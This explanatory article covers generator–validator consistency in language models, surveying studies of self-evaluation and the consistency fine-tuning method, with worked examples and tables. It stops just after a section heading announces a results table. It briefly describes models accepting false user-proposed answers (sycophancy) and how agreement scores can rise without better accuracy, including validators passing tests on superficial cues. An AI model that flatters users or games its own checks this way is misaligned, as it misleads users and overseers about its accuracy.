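# Generator–validator consistency fine-tuning in language models

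## How a model can give an answer and then reject it

Generator–validator consistency is the agreement between the answers a language model writes and the answers it accepts when asked to check them. Models often lack this consistency. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) reported this exchange, along with a test for such contradictions and a training method to reduce them. The paper calls a model a generator when it writes an answer and a validator when it judges one, though some later papers say "verifier".

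Generator–validator consistency fine-tuning trains a model further so that its generator and validator roles agree. A higher agreement score does not show whether the model has better knowledge or has merely stopped contradicting itself.

### One set of weights, two prompts

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so "the" would be drawn about one time in three. The network adds the drawn token to the text, computes new probabilities, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The prompt, which is the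 text a user supplies at the start, does not change the network's weights, the numbers set by training.

The generator and the validator are therefore the same network given different prompts. In one example, Li and colleagues prompted the model for a correct and an incorrect answer to 89541 − 9374, and it wrote 80167 and 98815. The matching validator prompt repeats the question, adds 80167 as a proposed answer and stops where "True" or "False" should follow. The network processes 80167 as ordinary input, even though it generated that answer itself.

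A model's verdict can be read without sampling, by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify the sentiment of a sentence in the same way, using "positive" and "negative". Saying that a model "rejects" an answer means that, after the validator prompt, "False" or "No" was the more likely next word or was the word sampled.

Basic training adjusts the weights so that, in each context, the token that came next in the training text becomes more probable. The two roles can disagree because no term in that objective links the probability of "15" after the question to the probability of "True" after the equation. Shared weights make it likely that the two probabilities will move together, but they don't guarantee it. The roles can also disagree because the generator has to pick one string from an enormous number of possible strings,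 while the validator chooses between two words. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that each further token of a written answer compounds the difficulty.

Random sampling can also make a model reject its own answer. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "15" and 0.1 to "14", it will answer "14" in about one run in ten, and a sound validator will then reject that answer. Measuring consistency therefore takes many questions, not a single exchange like ChatGPT's.

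Two scores recur in such measurements. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes tiny, so researchers take logarithms and add. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then follows with 0.77, the pair has probability 0.34 and a log-probability of −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)): 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9, and −2.2 when p is 0.1. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compute log-odds for both roles:

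- validator: log(P(Yes)/P(No)), where each probability is a sum over several spellings of the word;
- generator: log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token.

### Four cases

Suppose the generator prompt asks for a correct answer. The answer is right or wrong, and the validator accepts or rejects it.

| Answer | Verdict | Example | Do the roles agree? | Role in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
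| Right | Accept | "15", then "True" | Yes | Neither |
| Right | Reject | "15", then "False" | No | Validator |
| Wrong | Reject | "14", then "False" | No | Generator |
| Wrong | Accept | "14", then "True" | Yes | Both |

In the ChatGPT exchange, the model rejected a right answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found another example in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Its most likely continuation of a sentence beginning "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. In both cases the generator was right and the validator was wrong. When a model writes a wrong answer, such as "14", and then rejects it, the generator is at fault and the validator's verdict helps catch the mistake. A measure that counts disagreements treats both kinds of contradiction the same way.

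In the last row of the table, the validator accepts a wrong answer. This counts as a success in a consistency score, even though the model has made an error in both roles. Davidson and colleagues use the capital of France as an example. A model can write "London", and it can accept the statement that London is the capital. Most people call the first error a hallucination. Davidson and colleagues associate the second with sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whatever the user has proposed.

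Even a well-designed consistency test doesn't check whether answers are correct. Li and colleagues define GV-consistency as the share of cases in which the validator's verdict matches what the generator was supposed to produce. A validator that accepted everything would agree with the generator every time, so they randomly vary which verdict counts as consistent, for instance by sometimes asking the generator for a deliberately wrong answer. A validator that ignores the answer then scores only about 50%. But a model that tries to add 7 and 8, writes "14" and then accepts "14" still passes, because the test doesn't use an answer key.

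Some papers on the "generator–validator gap" compare the two roles' accuracies instead of measuring this kind of disagreement. The accuracies can be equal even when the roles often disagree. For example, if the generator answers 100 questions and the validator rejects 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the two roles have the same accuracy but disagree on 40 questions.

### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

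A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how strongly the model favours it. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues therefore compare the generator's and the validator's log-odds over many candidate answers, using the Pearson correlation, ρ. This is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. If three candidates have generator scores of −4, −2 and 0 and validator scores of −1, 1 and 3, ρ is 1. Swapping the last two validator scores lowers ρ to 0.5. For Gemma-2-2B, they measured a ρ of 0.764 on questions about which category a thing belongs to.

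The correlation includes mismatches that the four cases leave out, because it covers answers the generator would rarely write. Gemma-2-2B accepted that a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". Whether that is a fault is debatable, since most people would say "dog".

Like GV-consistency, though, ρ doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. It doesn't even require sensible verdicts. In the example above, validator scores of 1, 3 and 5 would also give a ρ of 1, even though a validator with those scores accepts all three candidates.

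Unlike ρ, AUROC needs labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect. It is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers score 2 and 0.5, and two incorrect ones score 1 and −1. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for chance. AUROC can be computed for both the generator's and the validator's scores. It complements ρ, which measures how well the two sets of scores agree but not whether either set separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

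### Two readings of a rise in agreement

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on prompts paired with desired responses, adjusting its weights to raise the log-probability of those responses. In self-training, the responses are the model's own outputs. Consistency fine-tuning, in its original form, is self-training on only the generator–validator pairs that agree, without anyone supplying the correct answers.

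After fine-tuning, the generator and validator agree more often. The filter may have kept mostly correct pairs, so that training on them made both roles more accurate, or at least brought the weaker one closer to the stronger. But the roles may instead have learned to agree without either becoming more accurate. One may even have become less accurate, if a good validator has learned to accept a poor generator's wrong answers.

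Invented figures for 100 questions show how different these outcomes are behind the same agreement score.

| | Before training | After: better knowledge | After: matched behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Right answer, rejected | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Agreement | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Generator accuracy | 65% | 85% | 65% |
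| Validator accuracy | 75% | 85% | 75% |

The arithmetic behind the table applies generally. If A is agreement, G is the generator's accuracy and V is the validator's accuracy on the generator's own answers, all in percent, then the percentage of all answers that are wrong but accepted is (100 + A − G − V)/2. If neither accuracy changes, every two-point increase in agreement raises this percentage by one point. At 100% agreement, G and V must be equal, but both can be low.

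The formula may not hold for published results, because researchers often test the validator on answers the generator did not produce. Li and colleagues, for example, took many of their answers from a different model. Their figures can still show whether each accuracy rose or fell.

Real results can fall between the two readings. In one experiment, Li and colleagues applied consistency fine-tuning to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, on arithmetic questions. GV-consistency rose from 50.4% to 86.4%. The validator's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 62.3%, while the generator's fell from 39.3% to 36.9%. These changes in accuracy are small compared with the 36-point rise in consistency, most of which looks like matched behaviour. Li and colleagues also expect uneven gains when one role starts out much stronger, because the pairs that pass the filter then mainly reflect the stronger role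 and only the weaker one has something to learn.

The training data contains no answer key, so any gain in accuracy has to come from information already in the weights. Such gains are possible because much of what a model has learned shows up in its judgments but never in its sampled answers, as Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. A generator that starts producing answers that only the validator could previously recognise has become more useful, even if the network has learned no new fact.

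### Who relies on which role

Ordinary users mostly see the generator's output. Davidson and colleagues say language models are becoming the default way to look up facts, through chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. They also found that models in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families could verify some facts more accurately than they could produce them, so the gap persists in models newer than those that produced the 7+8 example.

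Developers also use verdicts in training and evaluation, where they are less visible. To make a model more helpful or less harmful, developers train it on pairs of responses that a person or another language model has ranked. Many use a reward model, which scores responses, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. For tasks without a single right answer, Jurafsky and Martin report that language models now grade the output more often than people do.

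In these uses, the four cases have different consequences. During training, a validator that rejects "15" pushes the model away from a correct answer, while one that accepts "14" rewards a mistake. If the generator also answers "14", comparing its answer with the validator's judgment will not reveal the mistake.

Matched behaviour does the most damage when a model's own verdicts are used to screen its answers. In the invented example, the validator passed 60 answers before training, of which 50 (83%) were right. After training that produced only matched behaviour, it passes 90, of which 65 (72%) are right. It no longer rejects any correct answers, which is an improvement, but it now rejects only 10 of the generator's 35 errors, down from 25.

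## 2022–2024: First measurements of models judging their own answers

When a generator and a validator disagree, training can move either one towards the other, and the better direction depends on which is right more often. Between 2022 and 2024, four research groups published measurements relevant to this question, and their conclusions seem incompatible. One group found that checking had an advantage over answering, while another found that models were no better at picking out their good answers than at producing them. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group set up its test. The models they tested are now old, but anyone who measures a newer model faces the same choices.

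### Asking for a probability

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models, trained only to predict the next token, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model sampled an answer to a question, then judged that answer in a validator prompt with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)" and called it P(True). The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), Lambada (a missing word in a story), GSM8K (school maths word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and a set of arithmetic problems.

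P(True) can separate right answers from wrong ones without being well calibrated. It is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers that receive 0.7 are right. It separates well if right answers tend to receive higher values than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. With a fixed prompt containing six worked examples, the 52-billion-parameter model separated its right and wrong answers noticeably well, but its calibration was poor because nearly all its arithmetic answers, right or wrong, received more than 0.5. Putting 20 worked examples from the same task in the prompt improved calibration more than separation. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped a good deal on short answers, but less on programs and maths solutions.

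Answers that a model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Larger models presumably also make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Kadavath and colleagues took this growth to mean that verification had an advantage over generation.

Accepted answers will be more accurate than the full set whenever the validator accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, even if it makes more mistakes than the generator. Higher accuracy among accepted answers is therefore weak evidence that the validator is more accurate than the generator. Suppose a generator gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the validator accepts 70 of the 90 right answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers rises to 93%, but the validator judges only 75 of the 100 answers correctly.

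### Both roles on one scale

Two other groups avoided this problem by scoring the generator and the validator in the same unit, answer quality. They sampled several answers to each question. The generator's score is the average quality of a randomly drawn answer, and the validator's score is the average quality of the answer it picks. A validator that picked at random would match the generator's score, so a difference of zero means that the verdicts didn't help to choose among those answers.

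Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used two answers per question in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned five OpenAI models to write answers, to say whether an answer contains a flaw, and to write a critique naming the flaw. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The other four tasks had answers that a program could check: adding two six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT), putting words in alphabetical order and answering reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, one measure was how often people preferred the validator's pick to a single sample. Even a perfect validator can score only 75%, because half the time its pick is that same sample, which counts as a tie.

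The validator consistently picked better answers than random selection did, except on tasks the model could not do at all. Another method chose answers by the severity of the model's critiques, after a person or program had removed the invalid critiques. This worked less well than the yes-or-no verdict for summaries and 3-SAT, but better for addition and reading comprehension. The shortfall on summaries stayed about the same across model sizes. Saunders and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not put into words. They also noted another possible explanation: a validator might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries are often flawed, and reject an answer without finding a flaw in it.

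The human ratings behind the summary results also had problems. Labellers found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries when they worked alone and in 78% when they could see critiques written by the model.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, studied a similar question in 14 models without training any of them. Each model wrote four answers, then saw all four and gave the number of the one it judged best. The tasks were TriviaQA, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (open-ended instructions, with GPT-4 grading the responses from 0 to 10). The selected results below give the accuracy of a random answer in percent, followed by the accuracy of the model's own choice.

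| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (base) | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B (base) | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 20.4 → 17.6 | 16.1 → 16.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 |

The researchers found no statistically significant gain in 54 of 56 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, with gains of 3.2 and 2.1 points. Having models choose among their own answers lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on TriviaQA. Neither more worked examples nor examples with written-out reasoning reliably helped.

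Some of these results are weaker evidence against self-judgement than they appear. In the worst case, LLaMA-2 7B on TriviaQA, 25.8% of replies did not name a valid option, and Jiang and colleagues gave each of these the lowest score among the four answers. When they asked the model to copy out its preferred answer instead, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 29.3%, although 28% of replies were still invalid. Without this model, the TriviaQA average rises from −1.0 to +0.2.

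The test could also miss modest gains. LLaMA-2 70B's 2.2-point improvement on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). And a validator can only help on questions where the four samples include both right and wrong answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same point about self-improvement in general in *Mind the Gap*. If a generator always takes the most likely next token, it produces a single answer, and no validator can improve on it. Still, the strongest models in the table gained very little, and neither explanation accounts for the losses among the Chat models.

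### A comparison with people

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tested whether models that write as well as people also understand as well as people. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and inference. Human raters judged whether each written answer was acceptable. To test judgement, the researchers asked models and people to pick the correct answer, originally written by a person, from a list. At least one model did better than people at writing and worse at picking on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7.

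Their hypothesis compares a model with a person who writes equally well. With g for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding, on a task t:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is some reasonably large margin. This can hold even when the model's validator is more accurate than its generator. If a person and a model both write acceptable answers 80% of the time, and the person picks correctly 98% of the time against the model's 88%, the paradox holds for that task although the model judges better than it writes. So these results don't show that the generator is the stronger role, even if the title suggests it.

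In another experiment, West and colleagues had the models write a text and then answer multiple-choice questions about it. The models made frequent errors, and people reading the same texts did better. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people would do at least as well on texts they had written themselves.

### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | Who wrote the candidate answers | Form of the verdict | Model acting as validator |
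|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | The model | Probability of "True" | Base |
| Saunders and colleagues | The model | Probability of a flaw, used to pick one of two | Fine-tuned on labelled verdicts |
| West and colleagues | People (right answers); datasets or GPT-4 (wrong ones) | Choice from a list | Instruction-tuned |
| Jiang and colleagues | The model | Choice of one in four | Base and instruction-tuned |

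A model has trouble catching its own mistakes because a wrong answer that turns up in sampling usually had a fair probability under the same weights used to judge it. Kadavath and colleagues checked this by having models of each size judge samples from models of every other size. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. A validator's accuracy on another model's answers can therefore overstate its accuracy on its own.

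A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how difficult the wrong answers are. On XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 picked the correct summary every time when the alternatives were summaries of unrelated articles. West and colleagues then made harder alternatives by swapping up to two names or other details in the source text for others from the same document and having GPT-4 summarise the altered text. With these alternatives, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%. Style may explain some of the drop, since GPT-4 wrote the hard alternatives and people wrote the easy ones, and human raters in the same study often preferred GPT-4's prose to human answers.

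Jiang and colleagues instead made the choice easier. They replaced wrong TriviaQA candidates with correct answers to other questions, so a question about a city might have a person's name as the alternative. The models were then much better at choosing answers than at generating them, though the same models had shown almost no such gain when the wrong candidates were their own mistakes.

The result also depends on how the verdict is read. In the arithmetic example above, accepting every answer with a P(True) above 0.5 would have let through nearly all of them, but ranking the answers by P(True) would still have put many of the correct ones first. It is unclear whether reading probabilities would have helped the models in the four-answer test. Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they asked two LLaMA-2 Chat models to score each answer separately, but the models wrote those scores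 out as text.

Tuning has no consistent effect in these data. When Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of their model trained on human preferences, its probabilities on existing test questions were far too extreme. Dividing its log-scores by 2.5 largely fixed this. With two options, for example, the division turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. It improves calibration but changes no verdicts, because the more likely option remains the more likely one. In the four-answer test, the Chat versions of LLaMA-2 did worse than the base versions on GSM8K at all three sizes, whereas the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3 8B did better than its base version. Choosing among answers lowered the LLaMA-3 base model's score by 3.6 points and raised the instruction-tuned model's by 1.0.

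Training models specifically to judge answers probably explains more of the difference. Saunders and colleagues trained their validator on 100,000 labelled verdicts for each checkable task, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The models in the four-answer test had only two or three examples in the prompt. The positive result in the first experiment and the almost null result in the second can both be right, because the first tested how well a model can learn to judge and the second tested how well it judges without that training.

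The exceptions among the untrained validators were Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, two Google models whose pretraining included filling in missing stretches of text. They gained between 4.2 and 6.0 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA by choosing among their own answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may favour generation over judgement, but caution that these models also differ from the others in their training data.

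### Which role should teach the other

Consistency training therefore cannot assume that either the generator or the validator is the more reliable one, even within a single model such as GPT-4. When West and colleagues asked GPT-4 for text under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, it was often better at checking whether its text met the constraint than at meeting it. Training on the validator's verdicts could improve the generator on such tasks. On news summaries with swapped names, the same procedure would often reward the false summary.

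Song and colleagues expect the validator to provide a useful signal in domains where verification is easier than generation. That is a sensible guess, but what is easy for a person is a poor guide to what is easy for a model. For example, people remained highly accurate on the hard summaries where GPT-4 failed.

Self-evaluation also needs to be measured on each task, because results from a related task can be misleading. Kadavath and colleagues also used an answer key to train their largest model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training only on trivia, the model's AUROC was 86% on new trivia questions and 93% on arithmetic, but 61% on Lambada, not far above chance. Adding Lambada and two other tasks to the training raised the Lambada AUROC to 85%.

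A developer would therefore have to sample answers on the task from the model to be trained, and compare its performance as generator and validator against an answer key. The sample has to be large, because a 2.2-point gain could be noise even on more than a thousand questions. The developer would also have to check the validator's prompt, since its wording or format can trip up small models that might otherwise have judged the answer correctly. The result may not hold for later versions of the model. In both the P(True) experiments and the four-answer test, validators tended to improve relative to generators as models became more capable, and Davidson and colleagues have since tracked both roles during training.

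## 2023: A consistency test, and fine-tuning on the pairs that agree

Many tasks have no answer key for checking a model's two roles. In October 2023, Li and colleagues proposed a consistency test that doesn't need one, and a training method that doesn't require choosing in advance which role should be used to train the other.

### A test that "yes" can't beat

The simplest test asks the model for an answer and then asks whether the answer is correct. In one of the tasks, the generator prompt gives a sentence, "The economy is bad", and asks for a more humorous version. The validator prompt asks whether the new version is more humorous than the original. If y_V is the verdict, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the consistency of one example is

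c = 1[y_V = 1],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The model's score is the average of c over all examples.

A validator that always answers "yes" gets 100% on this test, so training for a higher score could teach a model to approve every answer.

For three of their six tasks, Li and colleagues fix this by flipping a coin, r, before they prompt the generator. If r = 1, the prompt asks for a correct answer. If r = −1, it asks for an incorrect one. The validator's question stays the same, and an example is consistent only if the verdict matches the coin:

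c = 1[r = v(x, g(x, r))].

Here x is the question, g(x, r) is the generator's answer, and v is the verdict, which is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". If the prompt asked for a wrong answer to 7 + 8 and the model wrote "12", the consistent verdict is "False".

With a fair coin, the score depends only on how differently the validator treats the two kinds of answer. If it accepts a share a₊ of the answers written as correct and a share a₋ of those written as incorrect, then

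consistency = ½ + (a₊ − a₋)/2.

A validator that accepts 90% of the "correct" answers and 80% of the "incorrect" ones scores 55%, slightly above the 50% it would score by accepting every answer.

The generator can also lower the score, either by getting answers wrong or by giving right answers when the prompt asks for wrong ones. Suppose the validator never makes a mistake. If the generator gets 60% of its answers right when asked for right ones, and always gives a wrong answer when asked for one, consistency is (60 + 100)/2 = 80%. But if it gives the right answer every time, even when asked for a wrong one, consistency falls to 50%, the same as random guessing, although the model can produce and recognise every right answer. This is a realistic possibility, because developers don't usually train models to be wrong on request. Rodriguez and colleagues made this point in 2026 about a later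 method that also asks for incorrect answers.

In the other three tasks, the generator prompt never changes, and the validator chooses between two options, A and B. The coin now decides their order:

c = 1[r = v(x, g(x), r)],

where r = 1 means that A is the consistent choice and v = 1 means that the validator picked A. In the humour example, one option is the original sentence and the other is the rewrite, and the consistent choice is always the rewrite. A validator that always picks A scores 50%.

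When the options are shuffled, a validator can't gain by favouring one position, but it can still gain by favouring one kind of text. A validator that always chose the rewritten sentence would score 100% without judging humour. The coin-flip version is harder to game this way because the consistent answer depends on what the generator prompt asked for.

### Six tasks

| Task | Generator prompt asks for | Validator prompt asks | What the coin decides |
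|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right and a wrong answer to an addition or subtraction | Is this answer correct? | Right or wrong answer |
| Plan arithmetic | A change to one number in an equation, so that it hits or misses a new target | Does the new equation give the target? | Hit or miss |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or harmful reply to a harmful question | Is this reply harmful? | Harmless or harmful |
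| Question answering | A correct and a misleading answer to a TriviaQA question | Which of the two is correct? | Order of options |
| Style transfer | A rewrite of a sentence in a given style | Which text fits the style better? | Order of options |
| Prompt prioritisation | A text on a set topic that stays true to a persona | Which of two personas is likelier to have written this? | Order of options |

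In one plan arithmetic example, the prompt gives 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and asks for a change to one number that makes the result 52. Alpaca-30B, the open model used in most of the experiments, proposed 4×7 + 3×11, which equals 61. Replacing the 4 with 1 would have worked. The validator correctly answered "False", so the pair is inconsistent because of the generator's error. If the prompt had asked for a result other than 52, the same answer and verdict would have been consistent.

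Prompt prioritisation is the only task Li and colleagues invented. In half of the examples, the topic conflicts with the persona. In one prompt, the model is given the persona of a gun control advocate and is asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The intended response is to refuse in character. In the published example, the model instead began to argue that the right to bear arms is critical, and the validator reasonably attributed the text to an advocate for the Second Amendment.

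This task also contains some false alarms, because a text can satisfy both the persona and the topic. For example, a supporter of gun control might praise the Second Amendment for helping to establish that the Constitution can change. The validator could then name the other persona without contradicting anything. The researchers read 40 of the conflicting examples and found that such a text was possible in 22.5% of them, which corresponds to about 11% of the whole task.

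Question answering has a different weakness. The generator writes both options, and the test doesn't check whether either is correct. For Bruce Willis's real first name, the model gave "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as the misleading one. As the validator, it then chose "Walter". It would have been just as consistent if it had swapped the labels and chosen "John".

### Scores in June 2023

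Li and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and Alpaca-30B. The figures are percentages, and chance is 50%.

| Task | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 79.6 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Question answering | 89.6 | 86.9 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | 92.6 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
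| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

GPT-4 has the lowest average of the OpenAI models only because of the prompt prioritisation task. Without this task, the averages are 81.8% for GPT-4, 79.3% for text-davinci-003 and 79.0% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often refused the task's conflicting requests with a sentence naming its persona, which made the persona easy to identify. GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 never refused.

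The OpenAI averages also leave out harmful questions. The researchers omitted those scores because the models gave the same stock reply whether the prompt asked for a harmless or a harmful answer. A validator can't distinguish identical replies, so a model that gave the stock reply to both prompts, as its developer presumably wanted, would have scored about 50%. On the five tasks with scores for all four models, Alpaca's average is 61.5%.

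By the formula above, Alpaca's 53.9% on arithmetic means that the validator accepted answers written as correct only about 8 percentage points more often than those written as incorrect. For text-davinci-003, the difference was about 69 points.

Models tended to be consistent on the tasks where they were accurate. This is expected because the test penalises errors in either role, so the score is hard to interpret as a measure of contradiction alone.

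More capable models still have this problem. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve generate-then-judge tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Chance agreement differs between the tests, so they rescaled each score to (C − p)/(1 − p), where C is the agreement rate and p is the chance rate. Chance agreement then scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-4's 75.8% in the 2023 test would be 0.52 on this scale, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

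Across the ten models, agreement averaged 0.89 when the prompt asked for a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when it asked for an invalid one. Mistral Large's agreement fell from 0.64 to −0.44, well below chance. The pattern reversed for lists of attributes, where agreement was higher for wrong attributes (0.91) than for true ones (0.78), perhaps because a single doubtful item is enough to invalidate a list of true attributes.

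Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam benchmark. But within a model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. Ten models can differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, though it does count against choosing a model by its consistency score.

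### The training procedure

Consistency fine-tuning uses the test itself to select training data:

1. Give the model a generator prompt, x_G, and record its response, y_G.
2. Put the answer into a validator prompt, x_V, and record the verdict, y_V.
3. Compute c and keep the pair only if c = 1. This is the agreement filter.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the pairs that remain, so as to maximise the average of log p(y_G | x_G) + log p(y_V | x_V).
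5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with the tuned model, then fine-tune the original model again on the new pairs.

In the earlier example of 89541 − 9374, the model generated 80167 as the correct answer and 98815 as the incorrect one. If the validator is given 80167 and outputs "True", the filter keeps the pair, which supplies two training examples: the generator prompt followed by both numbers, and the validator prompt followed by "True". If it outputs "False", the filter discards the whole pair, including the correct subtraction. If the validator is given 98815 instead, the filter keeps the pair only if the output is "False".

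Suppose the model originally gave the generator response a probability of 0.2 and the verdict "True" a probability of 0.6. The pair then contributes −1.61 − 0.51 = −2.12 to the objective. If training raises the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.9, the contribution rises to −0.92 − 0.11 = −1.03.

Both terms are the ordinary fine-tuning objective, applied to two separate prompts. Neither compares the answer with the verdict, so only the filter connects the generator and validator roles. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model, and only the new data carries over from the previous round. The amount of data grows each round because a more consistent model produces more pairs that pass the filter.

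Li and colleagues compare their method with co-training, a 1998 technique in which two classifiers look at different views of the same example and produce labels for each other. Classifiers in co-training do the same job, while a generator and a validator do different ones. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also has a model criticise its own responses, using a written set of principles, but it treats the critic as correct and leaves it unchanged. Consistency fine-tuning can change both the generator and the validator.

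The procedure needs no correct answers, but it relies on outside help. Text-davinci-003 generated the harmful questions, the personas with their topics, and the list of writing styles. The prompts for arithmetic and plan arithmetic contained worked examples with the correct verdicts.

The method needed modest computing power. The researchers ran the fine-tuning on eight A100 graphics processors using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Plan arithmetic was the slowest task, at roughly 20 hours per round. Generating the data took about eight hours, and each of the six training passes through it took about two.

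### Why the filter matters

Self-training without the filter uses the same prompts, responses and objective, yet it changes the model very little. If a model accepts "15" in 60% of its samples, "15" is also accepted in 60% of cases in the unfiltered training set, so fitting that set perfectly would leave the model unchanged.

The filter changes these proportions. Let g₊(a) be the probability that the generator writes answer a when the prompt asks for a right answer, g₋(a) the probability when it asks for a wrong one, and v(a) the probability that the validator accepts a. A pair containing a survives with the verdict "True" in proportion to g₊(a)·v(a), and with "False" in proportion to g₋(a)·(1 − v(a)). A model that fits the surviving pairs exactly will therefore have

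new odds of accepting a = old odds × g₊(a)/g₋(a).

Fine-tuning makes the validator more likely to accept the answers that the generator tends to write when asked for a right one. It also moves the generator towards answers that the validator accepts, because when the prompt asks for a right answer, the generator's new probability of writing answer a is proportional to g₊(a)·v(a).

An example with invented figures for 7 + 8 shows how quickly this can work. It assumes that the model writes only "15" or "14" and fits each round's data exactly.

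| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "15" when asked for a right answer | 70% | 74% | 91% |
| Writes "14" when asked for a wrong answer | 90% | 92% | 99% |
| Accepts "15" | 60% | 91% | 99% |
| Accepts "14" | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| Consistency | 53% | 72% | 91% |

In the first round, for example, the odds of accepting "15" rise from 1.5 (0.6/0.4) to 10.5 (1.5 × 0.7/0.1), which is a probability of 91%.

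If "15" and "14" are swapped throughout the table, consistency still rises from 53% to 91%, but the model ends up writing "14" when the prompt asks for a right answer and accepting it 99% of the time. The procedure amplifies whatever tendency the generator and validator already share, whether or not it is correct. Li and colleagues argue that pairs that agree are more likely to be correct, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this, and it depends on how accurate the model is to begin with.

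Consistency can rise even when the validator starts out guessing. If it accepts both "15" and "14" half the time, initial consistency is 50%. After one round it is 69%, because the validator has learned which answers the generator writes as right and which it writes as wrong. A real model could learn this from superficial clues. For example, a correct answer would be smaller than 89541, so a validator could reject the deliberately wrong 98815 without doing the subtraction.

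This formula explains why fine-tuning can make a model much more consistent without giving it any new information about arithmetic. Real fine-tuning doesn't fit each question exactly, though, and the published scores were measured from the model's behaviour, not calculated with the formula.

### Three rounds of training

Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B for three rounds and compared it with unfiltered self-training. The table gives consistency in percent.

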